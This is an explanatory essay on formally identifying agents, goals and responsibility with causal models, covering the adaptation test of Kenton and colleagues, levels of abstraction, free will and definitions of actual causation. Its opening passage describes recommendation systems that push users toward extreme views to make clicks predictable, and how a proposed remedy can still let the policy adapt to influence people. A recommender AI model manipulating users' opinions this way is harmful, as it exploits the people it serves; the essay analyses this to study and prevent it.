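Adaptation sometimes happens in a part of the process that nobody was watching. Recommendation systems can nudge people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and other researchers proposed fixing this by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing those opinions.

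Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this argument. Developers commonly build such a model from data on how past users behaved. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. The policy would adapt to how recommendations influence people, which counts as goal-directed influence under the test. The proposal's diagram did not show this path because it left out the rules that determine the variables. A different way of making the predictions could remove the path, so the developers' choice of data determines whether the remedy works.

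We can know where the adaptation took place without knowing whether anyone intended the result. Here, the developers might have meant to prevent the influence that their choice of data made possible.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms identify every decision, goal and agent correctly if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
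|---|---|
| 1. Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, in which decisions lead causally to goals | Agents that share a goal, and agents whose goals do not lie downstream of their decisions |
| 2. Every agent chooses the best available policy in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes | Mistakes, incomplete learning and changes that the agent fails to notice |
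| 3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same order | Switches without a reason, such as a mouse that changes sides when both sides are equally good |
| 4. Only decisions have rules with incoming terminal edges | Anything other than a decision whose rule adapts for the sake of its effects |
| 5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any fixed way | Systems with parts that nobody can alter freely, such as a national economy |

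Kenton and colleagues describe the last four as more benign than the first, but the second and fifth are probably the most restrictive for anyone judging a real system. People make mistakes, learning programs often end up with a policy that is good but not optimal, and nobody can change how every other trader in a market behaves.

The fourth assumption is that whatever adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithms find agents of this kind, but it doesn't show that adaptation is the right definition of agency. Support for the definition has to come from how it classifies cases such as the mouse and the rock.

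The algorithms can still be useful when the five assumptions fail. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which they will find every decision, although they may also label some other variables as decisions:

- The model includes the agent's goal or a step on the way to it.
- That variable matters enough to the agent to shape its policy.
- The experimenter can make a change that alters the best policy.
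- The agent is able to respond to the change.

A tester who gets a negative result should go through this list before concluding that there is no agent. After a positive result, the tester should look for other explanations of the response. In *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) accordingly make a narrower claim than they did in 2022, saying that the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

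### Shared goals and indirect goals

Two examples in the original paper break the first assumption, and in both Algorithm 1 draws the correct map but Algorithm 2 misreads it.

In the first example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot observe directly. The person acts, the robot watches and acts, and then each acts once more. Both have the same goal of satisfying the person's preferences. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the goals they are connected to, so it assigns all four decisions to a single agent. This would be a serious error in an inquiry into blame, because the person knew the preferences and the robot had to guess them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what each agent can remember might separate the two, but they leave this to future work.

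The other example has two agents, each of whose decisions affects the other's goal. Suppose a regulator decides how often to inspect a factory, and the factory decides how much waste to release into a river. Inspections lead to fines, which affect the factory's profit. The regulator cares only about the river. An inspection doesn't itself clean the river, but a policy of frequent inspections leads to a cleaner river because the factory expects to be caught and releases less waste.

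Algorithm 1 fixes the factory's policy while it tests the regulator's. With the factory's policy fixed, inspections don't affect the river, so the regulator has no reason to respond to changes there. Algorithm 2 therefore finds one agent, the factory, and treats the regulator's decision as a chance event. The same would happen with anyone who acts mainly through threats, promises or deterrence. A tester who suspects this should let the other party respond before checking whether the tested party's policy changes.

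### What counts as a policy

Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on causal models of incentives, raised a more basic objection in a comment on the announcement by Kenton and colleagues. The definition works well once somebody has divided the variables into outcomes and rules, but physical systems are not already divided this way. A tester must already know what counts as the system's policy and whether anything that shapes the policy represents the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition was more useful for showing how hard it is to identify agents than for identifying them.

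Everitt replied that the division follows naturally when a situation repeats. An appendix to the paper shows this with a program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and receives a reward:

1. Record only the machine chosen and the reward received in each round.
2. The program learns, so its rule for choosing in round 2 depends on what it chose and received in round 1.
3. A change in how the machines pay out therefore affects the reward in round 1 and, through it, the rule for choosing in round 2.
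4. Leave the choice and reward of round 1 out of the model. A direct link now runs from the payout rule to the choice rule.
5. Merge the rules of the two rounds, so that changing the payout rule means changing it in both rounds, and observing the choice rule means observing it in round 2.

The link is terminal, so the algorithms identify the choice of machine as a decision and the reward as its goal. The tester did not have to specify in advance which was the decision and which was the goal.

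This answer works well for systems that act many times and learn in between, as a great deal of software does, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round. A thermostat might check every midnight whether the room became warmer while the heater was on, and reverse its switch if the room became colder. Its program never changes, so its policy is fixed if "policy" means the whole program. But if each day is a round and the policy is that day's switching rule, the policy changes the day after someone replaces the heater with a cooling device.

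Abel and colleagues regard this as a general problem. Whether a policy that always gives the same output for the same input counts as adaptive may depend on whether any change of output is enough or the rule itself must change. For the midnight thermostat, the daily description is more useful to an investigator because it shows that the device can correct itself without its designer. Investigators should state which description their verdict relies on.

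In the discussion of the announcement by Kenton and colleagues, Leventov argued that if nobody can intervene on a rule, and it is visible only through its outcomes, then the rule in the model is whatever the modeller imagines it to be. Leventov also objected to the idea that policies stay fixed within a round, because a person can change policy after a single event, and other people can anticipate this and plan for it.

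Everitt answered concerns about practicality by saying that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. The experiment has to be possible in principle, and its main value is to make informal arguments precise. Testers can often carry out the experiment on software, for example by running a copy of a program in a simulated market and changing how the simulated buyers respond.

### Proper agents

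Replying to Carey, Everitt also distinguished systems that are agents in themselves, which he proposed calling "proper agents", from systems that only inherit agency from the process that made them. Evolution would have given people other reflexes in other surroundings, so whatever agency a spinal reflex shows comes from evolution, much as the thermostat's comes from its designers. People are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, which the ant probably can't do. Everitt called these thoughts half-developed and gave no formal definition.

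In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues supply some of what a definition would need. They note that adaptation can happen on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Following Dennett, they distinguish agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. Their idea of testing changes on different timescales suggests a way to look for proper agents. An investigator could change what the system's actions cause, prevent anyone from redesigning or retraining it, and wait to see whether its policy changes. If it does, the system did the adapting.

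They also propose measuring how well a system adapts, for example by its regret, the difference between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. When the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that keeps going right finds it with a chance of 0.30 instead of 0.70, so its regret is 0.40 per trial. If it takes ten trials to change its policy, it finds on average four fewer pieces of cheese than it would have with the best policy. When buyers will pay no more than 100, the frozen coin seller misses out on a profit of 2 per buyer until someone rewrites its rule.

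How quickly and how well a system adapts is separate from the range of changes it can adapt to. A delivery robot may quickly find a way around a blocked street and still be unable to take on a different job. MacDermott and colleagues would describe it as robust to changes in its environment but hard to retarget. A report on a real system can state which changes the system adapted to, how fast and how well, which is more informative than a yes or no.

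### How precisely the test identifies a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and others that scores how well a proposed goal predicts a system's behaviour, but some of their objections also bear on the adaptation test.

One example is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No route leads to cheese, so an observer can't tell whether the mouse is searching for it or wandering at random. The adaptation test works better here than observation alone, because the experimenter can add cheese and see whether the mouse's policy changes.

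Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can swap the cheese for cream cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but no finite set of changes can rule out every more specific goal. The experimenter should therefore describe the goal only as precisely as the experiments allow. If they changed only the cheese's location, they can conclude only that the mouse's policy responds to where the cheese is.

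Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find that move grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Algorithm 1 avoids part of this difficulty by fixing one mouse's policy while testing the other's. That is possible in a simulation, but a tester in a live market cannot fix the policies of all the other traders.

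In the adaptation test, the tester chooses the variables and the change to make, but whether the policy then changes is a fact about the system. The conclusion that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system therefore seems too strong for this test.

### When several agents act as one

Actor-critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, show why the adapting part can be hard to locate. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring and adjusts its predictions to match the actual reward. The other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The system as a whole aims to obtain reward, although neither component does so on its own.

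The adaptation test finds two agents here. If someone changes what the actions lead to but the critic's predictions stay fixed, nothing prompts the actor to change its policy. If the critic is free to respond, its predictions change and the actor adapts its policy to them. Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler model with one agent that pursues reward. They called it an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, but did not prove this.

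In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) require that any rule change in the detailed model have the same results as the matching change in the simpler model. They prove that the one-agent model meets this requirement in the one-step case. Both descriptions of the actor-critic system are therefore correct, at different levels of detail.

Their definition of an agent is also broader. A system is an agent with respect to a goal and a standard of rationality if, in every situation, its policy is one that the standard allows for that goal. Their usual standard requires the policy to be the best response to everything else in the model. They also define a first-mover standard, under which an agent chooses while expecting others to adapt to its choice, as the regulator does in the river example.

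A frozen policy trivially meets the broad definition, because any policy is optimal for a goal under which all outcomes are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two situations. This excludes the rock but not the spring, whose stiffness changes with the steel and which also counts as pursuing that goal. The second condition for a terminal edge does exclude the spring, so a tester should keep using that condition.

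Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to see when a group behaves like one agent. Each country set its pollution level by vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as a single agent responding to the others. They then compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that the levels would stay the same.

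| How each country decided | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, in which voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The citizens' preferences came from the same model in all three cases, so the difference was in how each country turned them into a decision. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones.

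They also prove that a group as a whole is not a non-trivial agent if each component's rule stays fixed whatever happens to the other rules. An investigator who finds that a collection of fixed programs adapts as a whole should therefore look for a component that is not fixed, such as an employee who adjusts the settings.

The result holds only if the description of the group keeps every distinction between its inputs. Suppose a frozen program buys whenever the price is below 50, and an observer records each price only as "under 100" or "100 and over". If prices drift from around 40 to around 80, the program stops buying even though the recorded input is still "under 100". To this observer, the program's rule seems to have changed.

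## Checking the verdict against other boundaries and variables

Two auditors test the experimenting coin seller on the same afternoon and reach different verdicts because they record different variables. One records market prices, quotes, sales and profit. She stops the buyers from paying more than 100, and the program lowers its quote. When she makes sales independent of the quotes, the program no longer responds to changes in what buyers will pay, so she concludes that it is an agent. The other auditor records only market prices and quotes. His model contains nothing that the quotes affect, so he cannot change their effects, and the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues would report no agent.

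Both auditors ran the adaptation test correctly on the same program. They disagree because they chose different variables before they began.

### Three models of a thermometer

Leaving out a variable can also move the decision or the goal to another place. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines which thermometer gets built, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers each include different variables:

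| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the full model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale or the factory read blueprints by another convention. If the model leaves out the blueprint variable, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the correctness variable instead, the designer seems to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake.

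The models don't contradict each other, because "the rule for the thermometer" means different things in them. If the model includes the blueprint, the rule is how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer, and a new temperature scale doesn't affect that. Without the blueprint, the rule is which thermometers get made, which a new scale does affect.

In general, if a model omits a decision, the algorithms label the decision's direct effects as decisions. If it omits a goal, they label the goal's direct causes as goals. A decision in an odd place is therefore a reason for a judge to look for a missing cause, and an odd goal is a reason to look for a missing effect.

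All three modellers find an agent. In the discussion of the announcement by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton expected that replacing detailed variables with coarser ones would not usually change whether a model contains any agents, although it could change how many. Kenton had no results to support this, and the 2022 paper allows that the level of detail may affect whether a tester discovers agents. One limit, shown by the auditor with only prices and quotes, is that the model must keep something the decision is meant to affect.

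### One learner as two agents or one

The actor-critic learner is a case where the number of agents changes. Suppose such a learner chooses between two adverts and gets a reward when somebody buys. Advert A brings 20% of the people who see it into the shop, and advert B brings 70%. Of those who visit, 90% buy, and of those who stay away, 10% buy online. An accurate critic predicts these chances of a purchase:

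- advert A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- advert B: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor therefore chooses B. If the adverts swap effects, it keeps choosing B until the critic's predictions also swap, and until then only 26% of people buy.

The detailed model contains two agents. The actor's goal is a high prediction, and the critic's goal is a small error, measured as the squared difference between prediction and reward. The coarser model, which Jørgensen and colleagues proved valid, leaves out the critic and contains one agent, whose goal is purchases.

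Some models of the same learner are wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out one that looks reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is a mechanism that carries out the critic's advice. The system chooses whichever advert brings in more buyers, but an analyst using this model would conclude that it isn't trying to influence whether people visit or buy, because the critic's goal is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues explain that their algorithms would prevent this mistake, because experiments would show that the actor's rule adapts. Once the modeller has chosen which variables to include, the experiments determine which of them are decisions.

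Merging two agents into one can also fail, even if they share a goal. Suppose two warehouse managers each choose between old and new labels. The firm gains 1 if both use old labels, 2 if both use new ones, and nothing if the labels don't match. Both managers want the firm to gain as much as possible. But if both use old labels, neither can increase the firm's gain by switching alone, so they may never switch.

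A single agent in charge of both warehouses would always choose new labels. Jørgensen and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and conclude that the one-agent model is invalid because it allows only one outcome, while the detailed model allows two. Treating the managers as one agent would work if each chose labels expecting the other to adapt. An investigator therefore needs to know how the parties respond to each other before treating them as one.

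### Levels of abstraction

The idea that a verdict on agency depends on a chosen description is older than these causal models. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) judge agency at a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features (observables) that an observer has chosen to record. At a given level, they check whether a system interacts with its environment (interactivity), changes state without a prompt (autonomy) and changes its own rules (adaptability).

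B2C2's program shows how much the level matters. A customer who saw only its quotes would have seen them follow the market and then suddenly jump, and might reasonably have thought the program had changed its rule. An engineer who could also see the code and the list of open orders would have found one fixed rule that included the default price. The program therefore seems adaptable at the customer's level but not at the engineer's.

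Autonomy can depend on the level in the same way. Suppose a program updates its quote every minute. If the clock is part of the program, the program changes state without a stimulus, but if the clock is outside the program, each tick is a stimulus.

*Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends such levels as an epistemological method, a way of knowing and describing a system. An observer can use the method without claiming that the world itself is divided into levels. The method also allows one level to be better than another for a given purpose. Here the engineer's level is better for predicting prices, because someone using it could have foreseen the jump.

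### Four choices before a verdict

Abel and colleagues extend this relativity to each of their four conditions for agency. Their argument runs as follows.

Anyone judging whether a system is an agent must first decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, an engineer can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers. Jiang showed in 2019 that which policy counts as best can depend on this choice.

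Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the model. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, but only a model that includes the ball or its operator can show this. The judge also needs a standard for telling real goals from invented ones, since an observer can invent a goal to fit any behaviour. The judge must also say what counts as adaptation. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

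This is a good argument that a judge has to make choices before measuring agency. But Abel and colleagues also call the choices "arbitrary", which doesn't follow. A surveyor has to choose what to measure about a field and in what unit, but some choices of what to measure are useless to a farmer. The four conditions may also each depend on a judge's choices without every verdict about agency depending on them. If a rock has no real goal by any reasonable standard, it is not an agent in any reasonable frame, wherever a judge draws its boundary.

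Abel and colleagues left a mathematical definition of reference frames to future work. Some later papers include the choice of frame in their definitions of agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), for example, defines an agent relative to stated choices of what is outside it, what counts as an object and how long to observe. The agent must be able to maintain its existence, remain recognisable as an object and make a difference to what is outside it. This definition makes its dependence on a frame explicit, but it doesn't prove that every definition of agency must depend on one.

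*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent and its environment by the signals that pass between them. The agent maps the history of those signals to actions, and the environment maps the same history to observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" therefore swaps the agent and the environment. An exchange could be a trading program's environment, or an agent whose environment is the trading program. The adaptation test can distinguish them, because a tester can change what each one's outputs cause and see whether its policy changes.

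### Is the choice arbitrary?

A measurement can depend on a frame and still be objective, although Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and neither fact depends on anyone's opinion. Similarly, whether a program's rule changes within a day is a fact, and so is whether it changes within a month of weekly retraining.

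The comparison with motion is limited because physicists have general rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while nobody has a general rule for converting verdicts on agency. Jørgensen and colleagues supply part of such a rule by specifying when a coarser model agrees with a more detailed one.

Kagan and colleagues propose looking at a system's internal processing instead. They distinguish systems that react without memory, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their own activity. Only the third kind can be agents, which excludes thermostats, though changing rules alone do not make a system an agent.

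Their test still requires choices about boundaries. They list on/off thermostats as memoryless and "bang-bang" thermostats as having memory, but "bang-bang" is another term for on/off control. Both classifications can be right. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, what it does depends on whether the heater is already running. If the thermostat stores that information, it has memory, but if it receives the information from the heater as an input, it needs none. Neither description makes the thermostat an agent.

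Others look for a basis for agency that doesn't depend on an observer. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) favours an account of how a system initiates its own actions, partly because outside judgements may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases agency on a system's own organisation. It argues that a system isn't an agent just because it has a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates its inside from its outside. These accounts may give organisms a natural boundary, but they help less with a trading program, whose boundary depends mostly on how engineers divided up the software.

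For software, the purpose of the inquiry rules out many frames. Investigators who want to know who caused a batch of thermometers to give wrong readings need a model that includes the blueprint, but someone who only wants to know whether the factory's thermometers match the current scale can leave it out.

Checking predictive power rules out more frames. If a manager adjusts the frozen coin seller's margin every Friday, a model of the program alone correctly predicts that it will keep adding 2 to the market price until Friday, but its predictions for the next month will probably be wrong. Several frames may pass both checks, but they usually answer different questions, such as what the program will do today and what the business will do this month.

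### When a defendant chooses the frame

These checks matter most when someone has an interest in the result. Suppose a firm retrains its coin-selling program every week to raise profit, and the program learns to overcharge customers who don't check the market price. The firm could make itself look less responsible in several ways:

- It could model a single day. The policy is frozen during the day, so the program fails the adaptation test and the overcharging looks like an accident.
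- It could leave out its own choice of training method. As with the thermometer without a blueprint, the program would then appear to make the decision.
- It could leave out profit. Completed sales would then appear to be the goal, and the firm could claim that it was only trying to serve more customers.

A claimant can also misrepresent the situation, for example by treating the firm and its program as one agent so that every quote looks like a deliberate choice by management. That model would fail if the managers didn't respond to changes as it predicts.

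*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Choosing a level at which the program looks adaptable cannot settle this, because the designer still wrote the program, decided what it could change and released it. Floridi and Sanders also separate moral agency from responsibility, so a designer cannot escape blame merely by showing that the program is an agent in their sense.

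A court or regulator should therefore choose the frame before it sees the test results. The model should include the harm and every person or process that could have changed the policy during the relevant period. The Singapore judges did something similar when they considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. Either side could propose another frame but should have to say what it predicts better.

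Investigators who compare two systems should also use the same frame for both. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* likewise limits its comparisons to matched choices. It would be unfair to include weekly retraining when testing one firm's program but leave it out when testing a competitor's.

### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues give practical advice on choosing variables. The variables should represent things that matter to the inquiry, either as outcomes or as ways to influence them. They should also meet these requirements:

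1. Each variable must be measurable. "Market confidence" is too vague, but investigators can count the open orders on an exchange.
2. It must be clear how to intervene on each variable and on its rule. A tester can set a quote by typing it in, and can change the rule for sales by changing how simulated buyers respond.
3. The values must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive. If a program sometimes stops quoting, the quote needs a value for "none", and exactly one value must apply at a time.
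4. The variables must be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. "Quote" and "quote above 103" break this requirement, because nobody can set the quote to 104 and also make "quote above 103" false.

Goals can break the fourth requirement without anyone noticing. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible and another that wants as few as possible. If the model has a separate variable for each agent's success, the two variables are logically linked, so a tester cannot change one while holding the other fixed. It is better to include the number of bicycles as a single variable and record how each agent values it.

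The model should also keep outcomes separate from rules. Kenton and colleagues describe a problem in earlier work on programs whose actions a human can override. The program's policy could reflect how overrides generally work, but the program could not see whether a particular action would be overridden. A diagram in that work showed the policy as an ordinary decision, with an arrow from the override to the policy, so a reader could think that the program knew about each override before it acted.

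Even a good list of variables can become outdated while a system runs, so a test report should include the date the list was made.

### Reporting at least two frames

A judge should report the verdict in at least two frames. A useful pair is the system alone over a short period, and the system together with whoever can change its policy over a longer one. For the frozen coin seller and its manager, the results might look like this if the buyers stop paying more than 100:

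| | Program alone | Program and manager |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One day | One month |
| Variables | Market price, quote, sale, profit | The same |
| Who can change the policy | Nobody | The manager, every Friday |
| Response | Still quotes 102 and sells nothing | Cuts the margin from 2 to 0 and quotes 100 |
| Adaptation test | Fails | Passes, if the manager cut the margin because of its effect on profit |
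| What the result is useful for | Deciding whether the program needs a safeguard between reviews | Finding out who controls the margin and why |

These frames differ in boundary and period but use the same variables. The judge should also change the variables, for example by removing one at a time and adding the most likely missing cause or effect, and repeat the test after each change. If the verdict stays the same, it is more reliable. If it changes, the judge should report which variable was responsible. A finding of exactly two agents needs particular care, because correct models at different levels of detail can give different counts.

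## From agency to responsibility

The frozen coin seller and its manager together pass the adaptation test, but this does not show that either of them is responsible for a customer's loss. An agent can do harm that it had no way to foresee, and it can behave badly on a day when something else causes the harm. Philosophers therefore usually add three conditions, which Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states roughly as follows:

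- **Control:** the agent had control over its action.
- **Causation:** the action caused the outcome.
- **Foresight**, also called the epistemic condition: the agent believed that it could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by acting differently.

A hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit meets the first two conditions but not the third. The third condition is circular because it mentions responsibility. Each formal account removes the circularity by specifying what the agent must have believed, for example that another action would have made the outcome less likely.

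### Control and free will

List proposes a checklist for free will that applies to people and AI systems alike:

1. Intentional agency: the system pursues goals, guided by states that work as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not. List thinks that meeting the first condition entails meeting the second, because explaining a choice by a goal presupposes that there were options. For example, economists who explain a purchase by a buyer's preferences assume that the buyer could have bought something else.

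The third item requires that the system would not have acted as it did without the relevant state, and that it would act the same way in similar circumstances if it had that state. The experimenting coin seller seems to meet this requirement, because if someone changes its goal from profit to the number of sales, it should settle on a quote of 100, which every buyer will pay. The frozen seller has no goal to change, so anyone who wants a different quote has to edit its rule.

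The best-known objection to accounts like this, the consequence argument, comes from determinism. If the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, and nobody can change either, it seems nobody can ever act otherwise. Some reply that the past or the laws are not fixed in the relevant sense, but *No Easy Compatibilism* notes that many philosophers are unwilling to accept this.

List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the experimenting seller uses a pseudo-random number generator to pick the next quote to try. Someone who knows only that profit has fallen and that the program is looking for a better quote would say that it might try 100 or 104. Someone who also knows the generator's internal state can work out that the program will try 104. List considers the first description the relevant one because it explains the program as something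 that makes choices.

Critics doubt that the levels are so separate. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, formulates a version of the Consequence Argument that spans both levels. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the invented "atomic slit case" to argue that physical facts bear on what an agent can do. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that List's model is consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate. The worry is reasonable, since the generator's state does seem to rule out a quote of 100. But if determinism removed alternatives, it would remove them for both Boonen and B2C2's program, so it gives a judge no reason to treat the two differently.

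A more practical problem is that simple programs appear to satisfy the checklist. A chess computer, for example, compares the legal moves and picks the one with the highest score. List answers that we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a chooser explains it clearly better than a mechanical description does, and he thinks this excludes chess computers and thermostats. Excluding chess computers is debatable, because Dennett used them to show how much the intentional stance can add. List would also credit a system with free will if it were so complex that mechanical explanations were practically infeasible. Whether a system counts as free then depends partly on how well engineers understand it, so a firm could make its program look freer by documenting it badly.

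The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems do not act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. List compares a system that is waiting for a prompt with a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. On this view, a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody listed in advance exercises choice throughout, even though someone else assigned the task.

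Beckers asks for much less, counting any action that results from the correct operation of a current AI system's program as under the system's control. By that condition, B2C2's program controlled its sales at 10 Bitcoin. It probably fails List's checklist, though, because a plain description of its default price fully explains those sales. The word "correct" is also ambiguous, since Knight's order router did what its code specified, which was far from what anyone at Knight wanted. Beckers's condition excludes hardware faults and outside interference and leaves nearly everything else to be decided by causation and foresight. That suits an investigator tracing a harm through several programs, but List's checklist is the better guide to whether a program could itself deserve blame.

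### Two assassins

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. This question gives the wrong answer when two causes are each enough on their own. Beckers takes an example from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in which two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and each bullet is fatal. If either assassin had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed the victim, so the but-for question implies that neither shot caused the death.

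The most influential formal alternative comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They revised it more than once, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it further. In this version, a set of one or more events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
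3. No smaller set of events within it also meets these conditions.

The victim would still have died if just one of the assassins had not fired, but would have lived if neither had. The two shots together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it.

Holding variables fixed matters when one potential cause takes effect first and prevents another from doing so. Suppose the first bullet arrives slightly earlier, the victim collapses, and the second bullet passes overhead. The first shot still fails the but-for test, because without it the second bullet would have hit the standing victim. But if we remove the first shot while holding fixed that the second bullet missed, the victim lives, so the first shot is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed makes the second shot a cause. This result depends on including a variable for whether each bullet hit. In a model with only the two shots and the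 death, this case looks the same as the simultaneous one.

### The counterfactual NESS definition

Beckers starts instead from an idea developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). A set of facts is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. In the simultaneous case, each shot guarantees the death by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set, which guarantees nothing. Both shots are therefore causes. Indirect causes work through a chain of such steps, as when the shot causes the hit and the hit causes the death.

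Chains can also produce absurd results. Suppose the first assassin never fires and the second kills the victim. Because the first did not fire, no first bullet hit, which meant the victim was still standing and the second bullet struck. Each step meets the definition, so NESS implies that the first assassin caused the death by not shooting.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), also by Beckers, adds a condition to prevent this. An action is a cause only if some alternative action would not have led to the same outcome through the same variables, or through only some of them. Holding fire is therefore not a cause, because if the first assassin had fired, the victim would have died through the first bullet's hit, a variable already in the original chain. Firing, in the earlier case, is still a cause because the alternative chain passes through an extra variable, the second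 bullet's hit.

The two definitions disagree in some cases, including one adapted from an example of Halpern and Pearl's. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. Everyone agrees that A did not cause the death. The definitions disagree when C shoots only because B did not. The prisoner would then have lived if A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger, because B's gun would not have fired and C would have held back. Neither change alone would have saved him, so the Halpern-Pearl definition counts A's loading as part of the cause. Beckers objects that B still did not shoot, so A's loading should matter no more than before.

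Software can have the same structure. Suppose a vendor supplies a faulty main trading program that the customer leaves switched off. A backup program starts because the main one is off, and it loses money. On the Halpern-Pearl definition, the fault in the unused program is part of the cause of the loss.

In the other case, a gang leader orders a follower to shoot someone, and they both shoot at the same time. Both bullets are fatal, and the follower always obeys. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the follower did not cause the death. Nobody would have shot without the leader's decision, so that decision is a complete cause by itself. Changing only the follower's shot would not have prevented the death, and combining it with the leader's decision adds an unnecessary element to the cause. Rosenberg and Glymour, who devised the example, call this result "morally intolerable". A similar result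 could arise when one program instructs others and each of them does enough to cause the harm.

| Candidate cause | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two simultaneous shots | No | Part of a cause | Yes |
| The shot that arrives first | No | Yes | Yes |
| The shot that misses | No | No | No |
| Loading the gun that B leaves unfired, when C shoots only because B does not | No | Part of a cause | No |
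| The obedient follower's shot | No | No | Yes |

Beckers's results seem more plausible in the last two rows, but there are other definitions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), another of Beckers's papers, compares twelve and notes that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's account. An investigator can apply both definitions from the table to the same model. The choice between them matters only if they disagree, and the investigator should then report the disagreement, because the verdict depends on a philosophical choice as well as on the facts.

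### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how far an agent could have reduced the chance of a bad outcome. They compare the action with an available alternative:

degree of blameworthiness = reduction in risk × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

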